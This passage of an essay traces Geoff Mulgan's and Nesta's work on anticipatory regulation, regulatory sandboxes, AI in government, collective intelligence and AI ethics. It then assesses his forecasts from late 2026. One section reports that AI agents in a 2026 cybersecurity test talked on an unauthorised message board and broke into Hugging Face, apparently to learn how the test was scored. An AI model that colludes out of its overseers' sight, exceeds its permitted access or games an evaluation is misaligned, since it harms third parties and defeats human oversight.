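There is better evidence that Nesta influenced the white paper. In it, the government quoted *Renewing Regulation* on the competitive advantage of anticipatory methods, called for "an anticipatory approach" and described Nesta's work on drones and legal services. Its plans for experiments, flexible rules based on outcomes and more public dialogue also resemble Nesta's principles, but these similarities are weak evidence of influence because others had made comparable proposals. The government also credited recommendations from the Prime Minister's Council for Science and Technology and cited work by the Wellcome Trust. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had opened its regulatory sandbox, where firms try new products under supervision, a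 year before Mulgan's essay. Nesta named these methods and helped to spread them, but did not invent most of them.

The white paper also promised a Regulatory Horizons Council, an independent committee that would look for new technologies and advise ministers on the rules those technologies needed. OECD's *Turning Anticipatory Regulation from Principle to Practice*, a profile in the council's own words, traces the council to the white paper and to a letter from the Council for Science and Technology. The Horizons Council could only advise, whereas Nesta had recommended a panel that might control small budgets so that regulators could act quickly.

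The council's first four reports covered fusion energy, medical devices, genetic technologies and drones, and it often consulted about 50 people per project. The government accepted its advice on fusion. The council based its evaluation of these reports on interviews and its own team's reflections. Interviewees praised its independence and the range of people it consulted, but said it was too early to judge its effect on regulation. They also noted that it was short of staff, partly because the pandemic had drawn officials away.

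In October 2024 the government launched the Regulatory Innovation Office, which it said would take over the functions of the council and the fund. The office can pay for experiments, offer guidance and bring regulators together. It began with space, AI, autonomous vehicles and engineering biology (the design of living things for practical use).

Britain's progress in anticipatory regulation is open to question. Ahern (2025), in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation*, calls Nesta influential, but her examples of leading countries are Australia, Canada, Estonia, Finland and Singapore. She also warns that governments claiming to regulate in this way are often at an early stage.

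### Do sandboxes work?

Most of the evidence comes from the FCA. By 2019, 89 firms had used its sandbox. Nesta wrote that 90% of firms in the first group had "taken products to market". The UK Government said, more cautiously, that 90% had "progressed towards wider market launch" and that 40% had received investment during or after their tests. The FCA had more than three times as many applications as places and chose which firms to admit to the sandbox, so these firms might have done well without it.

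Giulio Cornelli and colleagues ran a fairer test in *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements. They compared firms that had entered the sandbox with similar firms that had not, and found that entry raised the capital a firm attracted by about 15%. This is good evidence that sandboxes help firms find investors, but it doesn't show whether customers get safer or cheaper products, which is more important for a regulator.

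The FCA's results may not carry over to other regulators because, as Nesta pointed out, sandboxes differ in their aims, in who can apply and in how they test products. *Closing the gap* (2022), the UK Government's literature review for the Horizons Council, summarises a World Economic Forum guide that warned that testing schemes could be expensive and help only a few businesses. Armstrong, Gorst and Rae thought the money would be well spent, because regulators have small budgets and a large effect on the economy. They admitted, however, that there was little robust evidence about which methods worked, and asked the government to reserve at least 10% of each fund for evaluation. That was sensible, and the problem persisted. *Closing the gap* describes a 2020 government study, based partly on 35 interviews, that attributed the shortage of evidence mainly to a lack of investment in evaluation.

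### Getting too close to companies

A regulator that spends months helping a company launch a product may start to share the company's view of it, a problem economists call capture. Mulgan recognized this risk in 2017 and thought greater transparency was the main protection against it.

Anticipatory regulation is hard to make transparent. Jelena Dzakula, a researcher at the London School of Economics, argued for applying it to companies such as Facebook and Google. She wanted them to tell regulators, in confidence, what they were working on, so that regulators could act before a product did damage. Companies would be reluctant to share such plans publicly, but secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a regulator is too lenient. One compromise is to publish what regulators learn once a trial is over. Four UK regulators did something like this when they ran a joint advice service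 on AI and digital products for a year and published their advice as case studies.

Mealings and colleagues are more relaxed about letting companies help write the rules, if both sides trust each other and want the same thing. Their example is Japan, where carmakers help develop standards for autonomous vehicles and have as much reason as officials to avoid a fatal crash. But Uber also had every reason to avoid one in Tempe, and its safety management was still poor.

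Excluding companies would not remove the problem. The Horizons Council warned in its summary report, published by the UK Government, that established firms with good political connections can shape rules to keep newcomers out. One of the better arguments for sandboxes is that they let small firms take part. The public also needs a way to take part, which most sandboxes do not provide.

### Sandboxes for general-purpose AI

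The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required every member state to have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2026. A company agrees a plan with the national authority, tests its system for a limited time and receives a report it can use to help show that it complies with the law. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority will not fine it for breaking the Act during the trial. The company must still compensate anyone it harms, and the authority can stop the trial if there is no effective way to reduce a serious risk.

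Ahern thinks the main advantage of such experiments is their small scale, which gives regulators quick feedback and limits the damage if an experiment fails. Small experiments suit an AI product with one purpose. The UK's medicines regulator, for instance, launched a sandbox called AI Airlock in 2024 and tested four medical technologies in its pilot. The regulator could ask what each product was for, which patients might be harmed and what evidence a hospital would need.

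A general-purpose model is much harder to test in a small trial. Millions of people may use it for tasks its developer never listed, and a trial of one use reveals little about the others. Some risks also appear only at scale, when many companies rely on the same model and it makes the same mistake everywhere. Small trials leave out these conditions, which is part of why they are safe.

Regulators can widen a sandbox to cover more sectors. Estonia has one that covers them all, and in October 2025 the UK government proposed an "AI Growth Lab" that would relax particular rules for AI products across the economy. A wider sandbox would help a company whose product falls under several regulators. It would still test products one at a time, however, and if a developer updated the model underneath a product after its trial, the regulator would have to decide whether the results still applied.

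## AI in government, AI for the public, and the move to UCL, from 2018

In February 2018 Mulgan turned from how governments should regulate AI to how they should use it. His Nesta essay *A roadmap for AI* predicted ten changes. He thought AI could eventually improve almost everything governments do, but doubted that it would make policy evidence-based or eliminate large numbers of public sector jobs.

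He expected the biggest early gains to come from the dullest work, such as sending tax reminders, making payments and running payroll, as long as officials redesigned the whole process around the software. He also expected chatbots to handle many enquiries about planning applications and school places, partly because they were cheap and partly because many people would rather deal with a computer than an anonymous official.

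Other changes would help officials monitor conditions and predict problems. Algorithms could assess the risk of violence when someone called the police, or identify buildings at risk of fire. Cameras and sensors could monitor bridges and factory emissions, and robots could enter places too dangerous for people. Saskatchewan in Canada and Allegheny County in the US were already combining data on whole populations to decide which families to help early. Mulgan also expected AI to help with teaching, mainly in maths and languages, and with public consultation through tools like pol.is. His last two changes were new kinds of job and new forms of regulation.

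### Dirty data and missing research

Mulgan warned that predictive tools inherit the faults of their data. American courts and prisons used a test called the LSI-R to estimate whether offenders would commit more crimes. Its designers had based it on men, and it predicted poorly for women. He also wrote that most public datasets were "a lot dirtier than commentators realise", which Nesta had just learned from its search for unlicensed houses in London. He therefore recommended machine learning where datasets were large and reliable and causes stayed stable. Neither the London nor the Essex pilot would have met these conditions.

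He expected governments to swing between enthusiasm and disillusionment as they bought products that failed to deliver. To avoid this, they would need to have their own experts, who could tell good products from bad ones, and to run more experiments before buying.

Mulgan's sharpest complaint was that he could find no government that systematically funded research on AI for its main civilian tasks, such as tax, welfare, education and criminal justice. Governments had invested more in AI than anyone else, but mostly through armed forces, intelligence agencies and universities. For civilian tasks, they waited for the military or companies to produce something they could adapt, and he could not understand why.

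Britain has since moved some way towards what he wanted. It announced an NHS AI Laboratory in 2019 and later set up the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI tools for public services. But building tools is different from running a research programme, and governments still depend heavily on companies' models.

### Three shifts and a poll

Mulgan repeated the complaint in July 2018 at FutureFest, Nesta's festival in London's Docklands, where Nesta called for three shifts:

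- Public funding: research funders should invest in AI that benefits the public, including tools that citizens, consumers and workers can use themselves.
- Public engagement: many more people should take part in discussions like those Nesta had run on AI and health.
- Global governance: the UK should lead international debate on principles, codes of conduct and new institutions.

Nesta supported the call with a YouGov poll. YouGov surveyed 2,022 adults in Great Britain online on 13–14 June 2018 and another 2,058 on 14–15 June, and weighted both samples to represent the population. Of those surveyed, 41% thought AI was at least as great a threat to mankind as nuclear weapons, and 42% thought it was at least as great a threat as chemical weapons. Cleaning was the household job that 40% would most like a robot to help with, but only 8% would be happy for a robot to do dental work.

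Nesta announced that 52% supported "some sort of international regulation". According to the announcement's notes, the figure covered "international regulation or limitation of AI to certain countries", as with nuclear and chemical weapons. People who wanted the same rules for every country and people who wanted to keep AI from rival countries could both have said yes, so the 52% is weak evidence of support for the global institutions Mulgan had in mind.

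*How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, 2025) reported that 72% of the UK public would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulations, up from 62% in the institutes' previous survey. These figures don't show a trend since Nesta's 2018 poll, in which YouGov asked about international limits and compared AI with weapons. But the later survey's question was clearer, and its result is better evidence for Mulgan's belief that people want someone to oversee the technology.

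### Designing intelligence around outcomes

Mulgan's advice to governments drew on the theory in *Big Mind*, his book on collective intelligence, which came out in late 2017. Before its publication, he had written for Nesta that health and transport systems could work much better if people connected their ways of observing, analysing, predicting, remembering, creating and judging.

He applied the theory to AI in Nesta's *Intelligence as an outcome not an input*. He argued that a government should start with a result it wants, such as better cancer care, and work out what kinds of intelligence that requires, whereas technologists tend to start with a tool and look for problems it might solve. Machines might supply prediction and memory, while people supply judgement where the facts are uncertain. Somebody then has to design the combination, including incentives to share information, common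 categories for data and defences against bias.

The combination also has to keep learning. Mulgan distinguished adapting to new data, which AI does well, from recognising that the existing categories no longer fit. In the London housing pilot, a model could have learned from each inspection to rank properties better, but it could not have shown the council that licensing was the wrong way to tackle bad housing. Mulgan thought AI could contribute little to the second kind of learning. That was fair for most machine learning at the time, but the language models of 2026 can be used to propose new categories and explain why the old ones fail.

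He also complained that investment in AI was many thousands of times greater than investment in collective intelligence, and suggested moving even 1% of it across, which he called a small rebalancing. If his ratio was right, the move would have increased spending on collective intelligence more than twentyfold, and such a small field probably could not have spent the money well.

### Forecasting mass killings

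The Early Warning Project, which tries to identify countries at risk of mass killings, is one such combination. Nesta's *The Future of Minds and Machines* describes how it worked.

Experts first compared pairs of countries and chose which one was more likely to see a new mass killing. The project used their answers to select 17 higher-risk countries. Over the following year, a crowd of forecasters estimated the chance of a mass killing in each and updated their estimates as events unfolded. Separately, statistical models, including a random forest, calculated risk from more than 30 variables, such as population size and measures of civil liberties. The project produced a ranking of more than 160 countries to help governments and charities decide where to act.

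The models could cover every country cheaply, but the project updated them only once a year and had few past mass killings to train them on. The forecasters could respond to a coup or an inflammatory speech the same week. Using each method for what it does best is sensible, but Nesta gave no figures on whether the combination predicted killings better than the models alone. Because mass killings are rare, it would take many years to find out.

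### Nesta's collective intelligence centre

In Nesta's *Developing a new Centre For Collective Intelligence Design*, Mulgan and his colleague Peter Baeck announced a centre to develop these methods. They thought that a few companies, such as Amazon and Google, had the necessary skills but that hardly anyone had written them down. The centre opened in September 2018 with plans for small experimental grants. It published a practical guide, Nesta's *The Collective Intelligence Design Playbook* (2019), in Mulgan's last month at Nesta.

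*The Future of Minds and Machines* followed in March 2020, after Mulgan had left Nesta. Its main contribution was a classification of the ways groups of people and AI work together.

| Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|
| AI analyses data from people or sensors | OneSoil combines satellite images with field sensors to estimate crop health |
| People and AI take turns | The Early Warning Project combines crowd forecasts with statistical models |
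| People and AI work on a task at the same time | Swarm AI guides a group towards a joint decision |
| AI connects people with knowledge or tasks | Wefarm sends a farmer's question to the farmer best placed to answer |

Nesta added that crowds could improve AI, for example by recording voices and accents missing from its training data or by auditing its results.

The report also helps explain when people are necessary. Epistemonikos, a medical search engine, uses machine learning to find systematic reviews, which are studies that collect and assess all the research on a question. The software works well because researchers agree on what a systematic review is and write them in similar ways. But in an epidemic, conditions may stop resembling the data used to train the model, and people have to notice when that happens.

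In the report's strongest result, a small group of radiologists using Swarm AI made 33% fewer diagnostic errors than they did individually, and 22% fewer than AI alone. But these figures don't include the most important comparison, which is with the same radiologists discussing the scans in an ordinary meeting, so some of the gain may have come simply from asking several doctors.

Nesta wanted a funder to put £10 million into the field, and public funders to devote at least 20% of their AI projects to public involvement or social impact. It also wanted central government to require every AI supplier to show that it used collective intelligence principles or methods. That last request was premature, since Nesta criticised existing projects in the same report for spending too little on evaluation. Its better advice was to ask at the start and end of every project whether it needed AI at all.

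### Against codes of ethics

By September 2019 more than 80 AI ethics frameworks had been published, and Mulgan thought they were achieving little. He argued in an essay on the limits of ethics codes that principles such as autonomy, justice and transparency often conflict, so nobody can deduce the right answer from a list. Some codes were also impossible to follow, because a company whose system learns constantly from live data may be unable to say exactly what it learned from or where its biases lie.

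He proposed "ethical strings", which attach conditions to a particular use. For instance, a hospital might let software read scans if a radiologist checked every urgent case, an outside panel reviewed the errors each quarter, and the hospital stopped using the software when errors passed an agreed level. In Nesta's experience, members of the public could reason well about such cases once someone explained the details.

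This is much more practical than a list of principles, because it sets out in advance what would make people change their minds. Mulgan compared the approach to case law, which judges build up one decision at a time. Unlike judges' decisions, though, the conclusions of a public discussion are not binding, so an ethical string needs a regulator or a contract to enforce it.

Mulgan also argued that ethics was unavoidably political, and that some professional ethicists had achieved little because they had grown too close to the companies. He wanted less time spent on imaginary dilemmas, such as whom a driverless car should save in a crash, and more on algorithms that already influenced medical treatment, probation and mortgages. He thought "fretting about the singularity", the idea that AI will improve itself beyond human control, was another distraction.

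### His forecasts in late 2026

That dismissal has aged badly. In the 2018 roadmap, Mulgan accepted that warnings about out-of-control superintelligence might be valid, but only "a few decades from now". Eight years later, the AI Futures Project (November 2026), a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its forecasters put the chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They could be wrong, but governments could no longer safely leave the subject for a later decade.

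Loss of control has also turned out not to require superintelligence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The incident soon became a standard example in debates about regulation, and Tiwari's *Can AI Be Governed?* (2026) opens with it.

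The break-in also supports Mulgan's prediction that complex, connected systems would fail in ways "no one quite understands", some through attacks and others through unforeseen interactions. Both happened at once at Hugging Face, where the agents' interactions produced an attack that no person had ordered. Mulgan's own examples from 2017 were easier to explain. The WannaCry software that disrupted the NHS exploited a flaw Microsoft had already fixed, and British Airways traced its computer shutdown to a power failure. Investigators could reconstruct much of what happened at Hugging Face too, but the harder problem was that nobody had foreseen it.

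Mulgan's forecast that AI would not replace doctors and teachers has held so far. He based it on Nesta's study of future skills and on the observation that each job combines many tasks, only some of which machines do well. If the AI Futures Project is right, that reasoning may not hold much longer. People might still want a human doctor, and the law might require one, but those are different reasons from the one Mulgan gave.

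### Leaving Nesta

Mulgan announced in January 2019 that he would leave Nesta at the end of the year. In *Me and Nesta*, Mulgan (2019) explained that he had meant to go in 2016, after five years, but had agreed more than once to postpone leaving. He thought eight and a half years was as long as was healthy for a chief executive. Nesta by then had more than 300 staff.

In February 2020 Mulgan took up a chair at University College London (UCL). According to the Centre for Science and Policy, the chair covers collective intelligence, public policy and social innovation, which closely matches his work at Nesta. He had declined to discuss his plans when he announced his departure.

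### From a national commission to global institutions

At UCL Mulgan took up the third of his FutureFest shifts. *The Case for a Global AI Observatory* (2023), which he published with Thomas Malone of MIT and several others, proposed an international body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The body would collect reports of AI incidents, keep a register of important systems and publish an annual report on the state of the technology, while governments would still make the rules. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI with a similar purpose, though without the register.

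He also became more interested in how governments organise themselves. In *Design, Policy and Government*, a set of slides from December 2025, he observed that most public institutions look much as they did 20 or 50 years ago. He suggested one alternative that he thought would suit the energy sector, an institution that sets common rules for sharing data and connecting systems but leaves the work to independent organisations. On AI, he advised governments to experiment and learn quickly, change how they buy technology, share data and evidence, and design combinations of AI and collective intelligence. Nearly all of this advice was already in the 2018 roadmap.

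*Knowledge Twins* (Mulgan, 2026) made the idea more specific. Each ministry would publish a "knowledge twin", a regularly updated account of what it believes causes what. A housing ministry, for example, would have to show why it expected a new subsidy to lower rents, with the evidence and the doubts. The twins would rely heavily on government-run language models to combine data, research and practitioners' experience. This gives AI a much larger role in interpreting evidence than Mulgan gave it at Nesta. Publishing the reasoning would let outsiders find mistakes, including those made by the language models. It would also give opponents a list of every assumption that turned out wrong, so ministers might prefer to keep the accounts vague.

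His view of the AI industry has hardened. Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction playbook*, argued that AI companies face a contradiction. To raise money, they have to say their technology will transform the world, but if it will, private companies are hardly the right ones to guide it. He thinks they escaped this contradiction by distracting politicians and the media, for instance by funding university centres on ethics but never on governance. He cited the UK's 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park as a prime example. The summit launched what is now the AI Security Institute, whose model testing he called important but far too narrow.

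Mulgan is right that voluntary testing can become a substitute for law. But it is hard to treat concern about model safety mainly as a distraction a month after the Hugging Face break-in, and the EU now has legal powers to test models itself. Others have returned to his 2018 call for British leadership, but their central concern is loss of control. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urged the UK to use its G20 presidency to secure global guardrails, and warned that the UK would need the support of the US and China.

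### Nesta after Mulgan

When he announced his departure, Mulgan wrote that Nesta's board would continue his strategy without abrupt changes. His successor, Ravi Gurumurthy, came from the International Rescue Committee, where he had led work on innovation. Within two years Nesta had a very different strategy. In its *Annual Report and Accounts* (2021), Nesta praised the range and quality of its earlier work but concluded that a "tighter focus" would achieve more.

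Nesta chose three missions: to narrow the gap between poorer children and the rest, halve obesity and cut carbon emissions from homes. Nesta (2025) called this a substantial shift from promoting innovation to developing solutions and spreading them itself. None of the missions is about AI or its regulation. Nesta now treats AI mainly as a means to its other goals, as with Ogma, an AI venture to support parents. The narrower focus makes success easier to judge, since anyone can check whether obesity has halved by 2030, while it is very hard to measure whether Nesta improved the governance of technology.

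The collective intelligence centre survived and houses much of what remains of Mulgan's AI agenda at Nesta. It runs public discussions and builds software for them. It has also worked with the government's Incubator for AI on an "AI Social Readiness Assessment", which measures how much people trust a particular AI tool in a public service and advises officials on the public's concerns. Officials can still deploy the tool regardless of the advice, so Nesta overstates the public's role when it says the method gives them "a decisive voice".
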